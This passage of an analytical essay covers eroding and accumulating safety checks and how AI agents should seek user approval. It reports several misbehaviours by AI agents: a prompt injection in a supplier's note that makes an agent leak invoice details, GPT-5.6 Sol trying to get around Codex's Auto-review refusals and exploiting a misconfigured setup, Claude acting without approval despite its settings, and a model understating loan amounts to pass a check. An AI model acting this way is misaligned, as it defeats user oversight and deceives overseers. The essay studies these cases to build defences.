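The space shuttle Challenger broke up after seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets, and a presidential commission concluded that managers had violated NASA's rules to keep to the schedule. Diane Vaughan set out to study this misconduct, but over a year into the work she found that the supposed violations had followed the rules, as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004).

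Instead, she found a sequence that repeated for years. Engineers discovered damage to the O-rings after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They then analyzed it and classed it as an acceptable risk. The next flight returned safely and became a precedent for accepting more damage. She called this the normalization of deviance, because something that would have alarmed an outsider had become normal to the people involved.

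NASA had something close to a safety confirmation. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, managers imposed a "launch constraint", which required an extra review before each flight. The project manager then formally waived it before every flight until Challenger. The official category "catastrophe" had also lost its force because it applied to more than 700 of the shuttle's 60,000 parts, just as the label "dangerous" loses its force when a program puts it on every prompt.

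Rasmussen's and Vaughan's accounts imply different outcomes for a check that takes almost no effort. If effort is the main cause of drift, people should keep performing the check. If reassurance from past success is the main cause, they will gradually stop taking it seriously. The Android experiment suggests that both matter, since warnings that were easier to notice slowed the students' decline but didn't stop it.

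*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies and lists production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening independent oversight as mechanisms already at work. The parallel is plausible, but many organizations have competitive pressure and a good record, so these conditions don't establish that a particular company's standards have slipped.

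### Why useless checks accumulate

People who study workplace safety often complain of the opposite problem, that safety measures are hard to remove. In 2018, Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, paperwork and roles that exist in the name of safety but don't make work safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues summarize that work in *Safety clutter*, explaining that clutter grows when organizations duplicate a check, apply it where it isn't relevant, or specify it in too much detail. Adding a safety task is easier than removing one, and accidents regularly prompt additions while hardly anything prompts a review of existing tasks.

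In myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire of Griffith University says that the organizations his group studied demanded strong evidence before removing a safety activity but none before adding one. He calls the result a "ratchet effect".

Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups with construction safety practitioners and observed work at 11 building sites. They distinguish practices that are worthless in themselves from useful ones that have become clutter because of how people carry them out. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) quotes a coordinator whose site still had a generic policy that no longer matched the work. Citigroup's list of 711 warnings looks like a useful practice that became clutter and could be repaired, because some of the warnings were valuable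 but the trader had no practical way to find them. A company that deletes clutter instead of repairing it may therefore remove protection too, a danger that Raheemy and colleagues also note.

Whether checks erode or pile up probably depends on who can remove them and what that person risks by doing so. A construction manager who abolishes a form may get the blame for the next accident, and the workers who fill it in can't abolish it. Software users, by contrast, can switch off a check or switch products, and until recently vendors had little reason to expect blame for a file that a user chose to delete. Checks are therefore likely to pile up where an employer or regulator imposes them and to erode where customers can escape them.

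Rasmussen observed that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike just by following them exactly. An organization can therefore keep adding rules while its staff do less of what the rules require. That combination would produce checks that remain on screen without protecting anyone.

### What systematic studies have found

There is little research on why companies weaken security features. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) reports a lack of hard data on how developers build such features. Its interviews suggest that most companies try to design for security from the start but have to put functionality first. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares commercial agents with research designs and finds that the commercial ones often make users choose between many prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely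 control. Neither study tracks individual checks across releases.

The closest thing to a history of checks in coding agents is a study of instructions that users never see, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to run all 1,911 stable releases of five agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and captured the first request that 1,886 of them sent to their models. The text about permissions and hard-to-reverse operations did not shrink between the first and last captured releases of any of the five agents. Over the same period, vendors gave users more and more ways to avoid confirmation prompts.

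This fits the idea that friction drives removal, since no user has to click through a hidden instruction. It is only modest support, because longer text isn't necessarily stricter. The agents' developers also removed nearly as many passages as they added, with 2,751 removed and 3,108 added. In the four open-source agents, where the team could look for reasons, 24 sets of changes to the permission text came with a reason, and only two of them mentioned safety.

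Safety policies at AI companies, by contrast, have tended to weaken. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of the frameworks in which developers say how they will judge whether a model is too dangerous. Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts failed to fully identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Companies write these commitments for themselves and can mostly revise them on their own, so one would expect the commitments to weaken over time.

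The 75% figure is probably somewhat high, because Zhu counted any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening. An AI model also did the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found weakened commitments, but notes that some revisions may reflect a company learning that its original promise was badly calibrated.

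Web security offers a larger sample. In early 2020 Chrome began restricting when it sent a site's cookies with requests from other sites, unless the site chose its own setting. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) cites a study of 5,000 leading sites in those months. About 4% fully adopted the new setting, another 4% turned the protection off, and 90% still specified nothing, so Chrome's stricter default applied to them.

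### What would settle it

Fourteen cases are too few to separate the effects of six predictors. Even if each predictor were only present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, most of them with no case. The predictors also tend to occur together. Payment authentication has a mandate, liability for banks and a measured fraud rate, so we can't tell which of the three mattered to its survival. Certificate warnings had a dedicated team, which also removed the false alarms.

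The cases are a biased sample as well. They became known because somebody died, lost money, complained loudly or published a study. The sample therefore leaves out checks that vendors quietly dropped without an accident and checks that have worked for years without annoying anyone. The cases also aren't fully independent, because several come from the same few companies and makers of coding agents copy one another.

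Release histories would be a much better test. Researchers could take a few hundred checks from many products, including products with no known accident, and install each release in turn, as Paixão and colleagues did. They would attempt the same risky action in every release and record whether the software asked for confirmation, which option was the default, and how many steps it took to bypass the check. They would have to code the predictors from the releases before a change, because anyone who already knows that a check disappeared will find reasons why it was likely to.

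A study should estimate the chance that a vendor weakens a check in any one release, because small differences in that chance add up over many releases. About 36% of checks will get through 50 releases intact if the chance is 2%, compared with about 61% if it is 1%. Checks that are still in place when the study ends should count as having lasted at least that long.

The best way to separate the causes of a check's survival would be to compare the same product across countries. A payment app may face the authentication rule in Europe but not elsewhere, and Google's rule for Android apps began in four countries before the rest. If a company keeps a check where the law requires it and drops it in other countries, the law is very likely the reason.

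All of this would measure only whether a check still appears on screen. Measuring whether it still protects users would also require planted test cases, repeated over months or years. Vendors are in the best position to run these tests, but so far they have mostly published approval rates.

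## What this implies for the design of agents

Agent designers have to choose their checks now, without that research. A good check stops dangerous actions and adds so little friction that users and vendors leave it in place. Asking the user to confirm every action does both poorly.

### Ask about consequences

An agent that rarely asks for approval can explain more when it does. Most approval prompts show only the next step, which can look harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and because of them the agent fills the report with the details of individual invoices instead. When it asks for permission to send the auditor that file, nothing in the request looks wrong.

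In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
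| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, and when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design. Real users would probably do worse, because they rarely see a run of requests in which half are unsafe. Hossain and colleagues cite a finding from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that an interface that helped people find errors faster also increased their false confidence.

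The timing of a question matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checkpoints to minimize the total time a task takes, including repairs. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes c seconds, each step goes wrong with probability p, and redoing a step takes r seconds. If the user checks every k steps, an error wastes about k/2 steps on average, so the cost per step is

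c/k + p × r × k/2

A user who checks an agent's work every k steps spends the least total time checking and redoing steps when k = √(2c/(p × r)), where c is the time a check takes, p is the error rate per step, and r is the time it takes to redo a step. With a 20-second check, a 2% error rate and 10 seconds to redo a step, the user should check about every 14 steps. An irreversible step can't be redone, so the agent has to ask before it takes one, whatever the schedule.

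An agent can reasonably ask users to approve its plan, since they push back on plans more often than on single commands. But that approval shouldn't cover an irreversible step not listed in the plan.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group answered a prompt for each of the 18 actions in a simulated day. Another group answered prompts for only the 10 actions that a model passed on to them, including all seven overreaching ones. The second group approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the first. Cutting the number of prompts by almost half didn't appear to help, though the sessions, at about 11 minutes, were too short to show the effect of months of prompts.

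People were also selective about what they approved. More than 80% in both groups let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but fewer than a third let it announce their trip publicly. Some of the "overreach" was probably help that people welcomed.

### Make actions reversible, and confine the rest

Where actions can be undone, undo is the best replacement for a confirmation prompt. An agent can edit files under version control, move deleted files to a folder it can't empty, and test database changes on a copy. Claude Code already skips review for most edits inside a project because they can be undone.

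Whether a command is reversible can depend on the state of the project when it runs. The command `git reset --hard` returns a project to a saved version, and it destroys work only if there are unsaved changes. Anthropic now gives its classifier information on whether such changes exist before the command runs.

Undo fails if nobody notices the error in time. A mail program could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, but that doesn't help if the agent writes them while the user is asleep. Undo also can't take back a password that a stranger has already read, and a colleague may act on a wrong figure before anyone corrects it.

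Confinement reduces the number of questions an agent has to ask by limiting what it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent in the Atlas browser can't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer. Users can also run the agent logged out of their accounts, so it can't act in their name.

Confinement often removes access that an agent needs to do useful work. An agent that answers email has to be able to send email, and a sandbox can't distinguish a good reply from a disastrous one. Boundaries can also have gaps, and some agents look for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of what models do just after Codex's Auto-review refuses an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and in 0.3% it exploited a badly configured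 setup. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, didn't try to get around the refusal in any run.

### Take permission from what the user does

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed that a user's ordinary actions should grant permission, without a separate prompt. To take a picture, an app includes a camera button supplied by the operating system on its own screen. When the user presses the button, the app gets the camera for that picture. The app can't redraw the button or press it, because the system controls its appearance and accepts only real input from the user. The button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't slip it under a finger that is about to tap.

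Roesner and colleagues found that their design would have ruled out 36 of 44 known flaws in Chrome, and 25 of 26 in Firefox, that gave websites improper access to users' data and devices. They also found that 95 of 100 popular Android apps could have worked without permanent access to anything sensitive. The design doesn't stop apps from tricking users. For example, they suggest that a hostile app could use location buttons as the circles in tic-tac-toe.

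Agents fit this scheme badly because the user makes one request and the agent then chooses dozens of actions alone. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends a distinct authorization for anything an app does in the background, which is where most of an agent's work happens. Part of the scheme still applies when the user attaches one file and picks one recipient, because the software can limit the agent to that file and that recipient.

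Newer systems try to work out permissions from the user's words. *AC4A* (2026) turns a request such as access to July's calendar into a formal permission, which the user can review and change before it applies. It can also infer permissions from a task description. But a language model does the translating, and it can misread a sentence in ways that an operating system can't misread a button press. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* describes a case in which the Claude chatbot created a harmless email draft without asking, although the user had set the tool to "Needs approval". When questioned, Claude said it had inferred permission from the request.

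Software can also predict how the user would answer a permission prompt. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy, rising to 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions. Such a model could remove many prompts about personal preferences but, like Chrome's model for notification requests, it doesn't predict whether an action is dangerous.

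### A short list that no standing permission covers

Some actions should require a person's approval each time, even if the user once clicked "always allow". Reasonable candidates are spending money, writing to other people, deleting something that has no backup, and changing access permissions. The agent can still group related actions into one request, for example by asking once about forty invitations and showing all the recipients.

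Some companies have built their own lists like this. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro completely block recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

Users seldom commit to such a list themselves, which is a reason for the vendor to supply it. In Yan's study, the people who wrote rules chose "never" for only 16 of the 140.

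The software also has to recognize the actions on the list. In a simulation, Yan used a language model to sort tools by their descriptions and found that a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. A list can also grow so long that people stop reading the prompts, so adding an action needs as good a reason as removing one.

### Agents that browse, buy and send messages

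People objected to confirmations in browsing agents from the beginning. When OpenAI released Operator, its web-browsing agent, Futurism complained that the agent's requests for confirmation threw "a wrench into the premise" of an agent acting for its user.

OpenAI kept safety confirmations in ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the agent to ask before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The agent asked in 91% of the test cases that called for it, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in 99.9% to 100% of the most serious ones. On sensitive sites such as a bank's, a "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse bank transfers and similar tasks, and it refused them 89% of the time.

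GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on confirmation for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-risk messages, according to a summary by Tabbit. If 0.98 means that the agent asks 98% of the time, it would make 20 of every 1,000 purchases without asking.

By September 2026 OpenAI was giving its agents, by default, a written policy on when to stop and ask for confirmation. It tested models with and without the policy in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files.

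| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented four-fifths of Sol's unauthorized transactions but only about a third of Astra's. As models improve, each confirmation prevents less harm and looks more pointless, so the pressure to remove it will probably grow. But Astra still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of these deliberately difficult tests. The table doesn't show how often the models asked for confirmation needlessly, which is what users complain about.

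The policy is only a written instruction to the model. An automated reviewer adds a separate check. Tenten reports that in another OpenAI evaluation of computer use, Auto-review cut unintended behavior from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra.

Products from the same company can differ widely in when they ask for permission. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT in May and June 2026, its ordinary chat asked before every action that its permission settings covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. Reading mail changes nothing, but it exposes the agent to prompt injection.

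Purchases can have protection that doesn't depend on a confirmation prompt. Beeble describes a Visa-backed scheme in which the user sets a spending limit, such as $200 per transaction, and usually confirms the item, price and merchant on their phone. The limit caps the loss even if the user taps "confirm" without looking. Visa's usual dispute rules apply if the agent buys something the user didn't intend to authorize.

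### An agent that makes 400 actions a day

Suppose an office programmer's agent takes 400 actions a day. The numbers in this example are illustrative, except those with a cited source. The tiered design sorts the actions by whether they are reversible and whom they can affect.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Whom it can affect | Prompts if every action needs approval | Tiered design | Prompts in tiered design |
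|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read project files | Nothing to undo | The user | 220 | Runs | 0 |
| Edit project files | Yes | The user | 90 | Runs | 0 |
| Run tests in a sandbox | Yes | The user | 60 | Runs | 0 |
| Fetch web pages, read other files | Not if data leaks | The user, outsiders | 18 | Classifier decides | 1 |
| Change shared files or calendars | Yes | Colleagues | 7 | Classifier decides | 0 |
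| Send, buy, delete for good, change access | No | Anyone | 5 | Person decides | 5 |
| Approve the day's plan | – | – | 0 | Person decides | 1 |
| Total | | | 400 | | 7 |

At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, 400 short prompts would take 109 minutes and seven detailed ones about four minutes. People would click faster or turn the prompts off rather than spend that long on them every day.

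The tiers also raise the proportion of prompts that concern a real danger. If one action in 2,000 is dangerous, the agent attempts one every five days. Suppose 60% of the dangerous actions are in the group that a person decides. About one in 42 of that person's prompts then concerns a real danger, so the person has far more reason to read them.

Suppose that of 100 dangerous actions, 60 go to a person, 25 go to the classifier and 15 run unchecked. If the person stops half of theirs and the classifier stops 83%, as in Anthropic's March test, the tiered design stops about 51. The 15 unchecked actions go ahead, but somebody who notices them can undo them. A person who had to approve everything and did no better than Anthropic's testers would stop 14. The tiered design is worse for an unusually diligent user who would read all 400 prompts and catch 60% of the dangerous actions.

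It also depends on sorting actions correctly into reversible and irreversible. If the software wrongly treats half of the 60 irreversible actions as reversible, the total number stopped falls to about 36, and 30 irreversible actions run without any check.

### Plant test prompts

A vendor could replace the guessed 50% in that example with a measurement. The software would occasionally ask the user to confirm a dangerous action that it would never carry out, and record whether the user refuses. Users would agree to this beforehand and learn immediately afterward that the prompt was a test. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to the X-ray scans that screeners examine.

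One test a month would be about one in 150 of the programmer's prompts, rare enough that it shouldn't change their habits much. The results would reveal little about any one person, because somebody who catches 6 of 12 tests in a year could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%. But 10,000 users would produce 10,000 results a month, enough to compare two designs precisely.

The vendor should also count how often users refuse safe actions, because a prompt that frightens people into refusing everything would have a perfect catch rate. The tests need to be realistic and varied, since users may learn to recognize a stock example, and the catch rate would then measure only how well they spot tests. Some tests should resemble the auditor's file, in which the danger lies in earlier steps.

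### Tie exemptions to measured harm

An agent could skip approval for a type of action as long as the rate of harm from that type stays below a set limit, much as European payment providers can skip authentication while fraud stays low. If harm rose above the limit, the agent would have to ask for approval again. The limit would be stricter for actions that can affect more people.

To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 causes harm, a vendor has to observe about 30,000 actions in a row without harm. The programmer's agent takes five irreversible actions a day, so it would need more than 16 years to reach that number. A vendor with 100,000 such users would reach it in a couple of hours, but a small group of customers could still suffer most of the losses even if the average rate of harm were low.

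Harm from agents is harder to count than harm from payments, because a customer usually notices missing money, while an agent could send a file to the wrong person without anyone noticing. A vendor that counted only complaints would miss these errors, so it would also have to audit a random sample of actions. Vendors can't get the rate of harm from system cards, because OpenAI and others make their tests much harder than ordinary work.

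### Record bypasses and give removals to someone else

Users will still want exceptions. For each one, the software can record who created the standing permission or turned on bypass mode, what it covers, and which actions ran because of it. The software should also let people cancel exceptions. Michael and Roesner found that once users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had granted access to a folder, they couldn't revoke it within the app for that session, and the access was still there if they reopened the session later.

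A record of an action is more convincing if nobody could have written it afterward. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that stores the evidence for an action before the action takes effect, ties each approval to the exact proposal, and signs the log so that outsiders can check it offline. In one test, a model approved six loans above its permitted limit, and a fixed rule in the system blocked all six. But the rule relied on the amount the model declared, so when the model understated a request, the system paid the loan and accurately logged the false amount.

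Logs help only if somebody acts on them. One remedy is to let someone outside the product team decide whether to remove or weaken a check, because the product team hears the complaints and benefits when they stop. That person should see the catch rate, the number of false alarms and the bypass records, and needs the authority to refuse, which NASA's safety office lacked.

The opposite danger is that this person keeps every check for fear of blame, which is how safety clutter grows. Requiring the same evidence to add a check as to remove one would help. This proposal has the least direct support of any here, because no study has compared software companies that work this way with ones that don't.

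### Automated review, human decisions or confinement

Anthropic thinks automated review should replace most human approval, because its classifier caught far more planted commands than testers whose own work was not at risk. A better test would plant dangerous actions in people's own projects and show them only a few approval prompts a day. If people caught more of these actions than the classifier without refusing many more safe ones, they should keep making those decisions.

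Others want people to keep deciding whenever the stakes are high. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer who checks actions on live systems himself, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens." The same planted tests could count against this view if they showed that people approve rare, serious actions as readily as routine ones, because their approval would then mainly determine who gets the blame.

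But part of the case for human decisions is that people can reasonably want the final say over what goes out in their name. Magnussen doesn't want Claude to write to people on his behalf, and a classifier that caught every error wouldn't change that.

Advocates of confinement, such as Simon Willison, distrust any safeguard that can produce different results for the same input. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, 12 enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgment, but none of those 12 both has formally defined rules and requires little effort from the user.

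This group's view should depend on how many serious losses come through access that the task needed. If most do, tighter limits would prevent few of them. In most of the accidents that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent already had permission to do the damage, but we can't tell from the reports how often it needed that permission. If it usually didn't, confinement could have prevented many of those accidents without any confirmation prompts.
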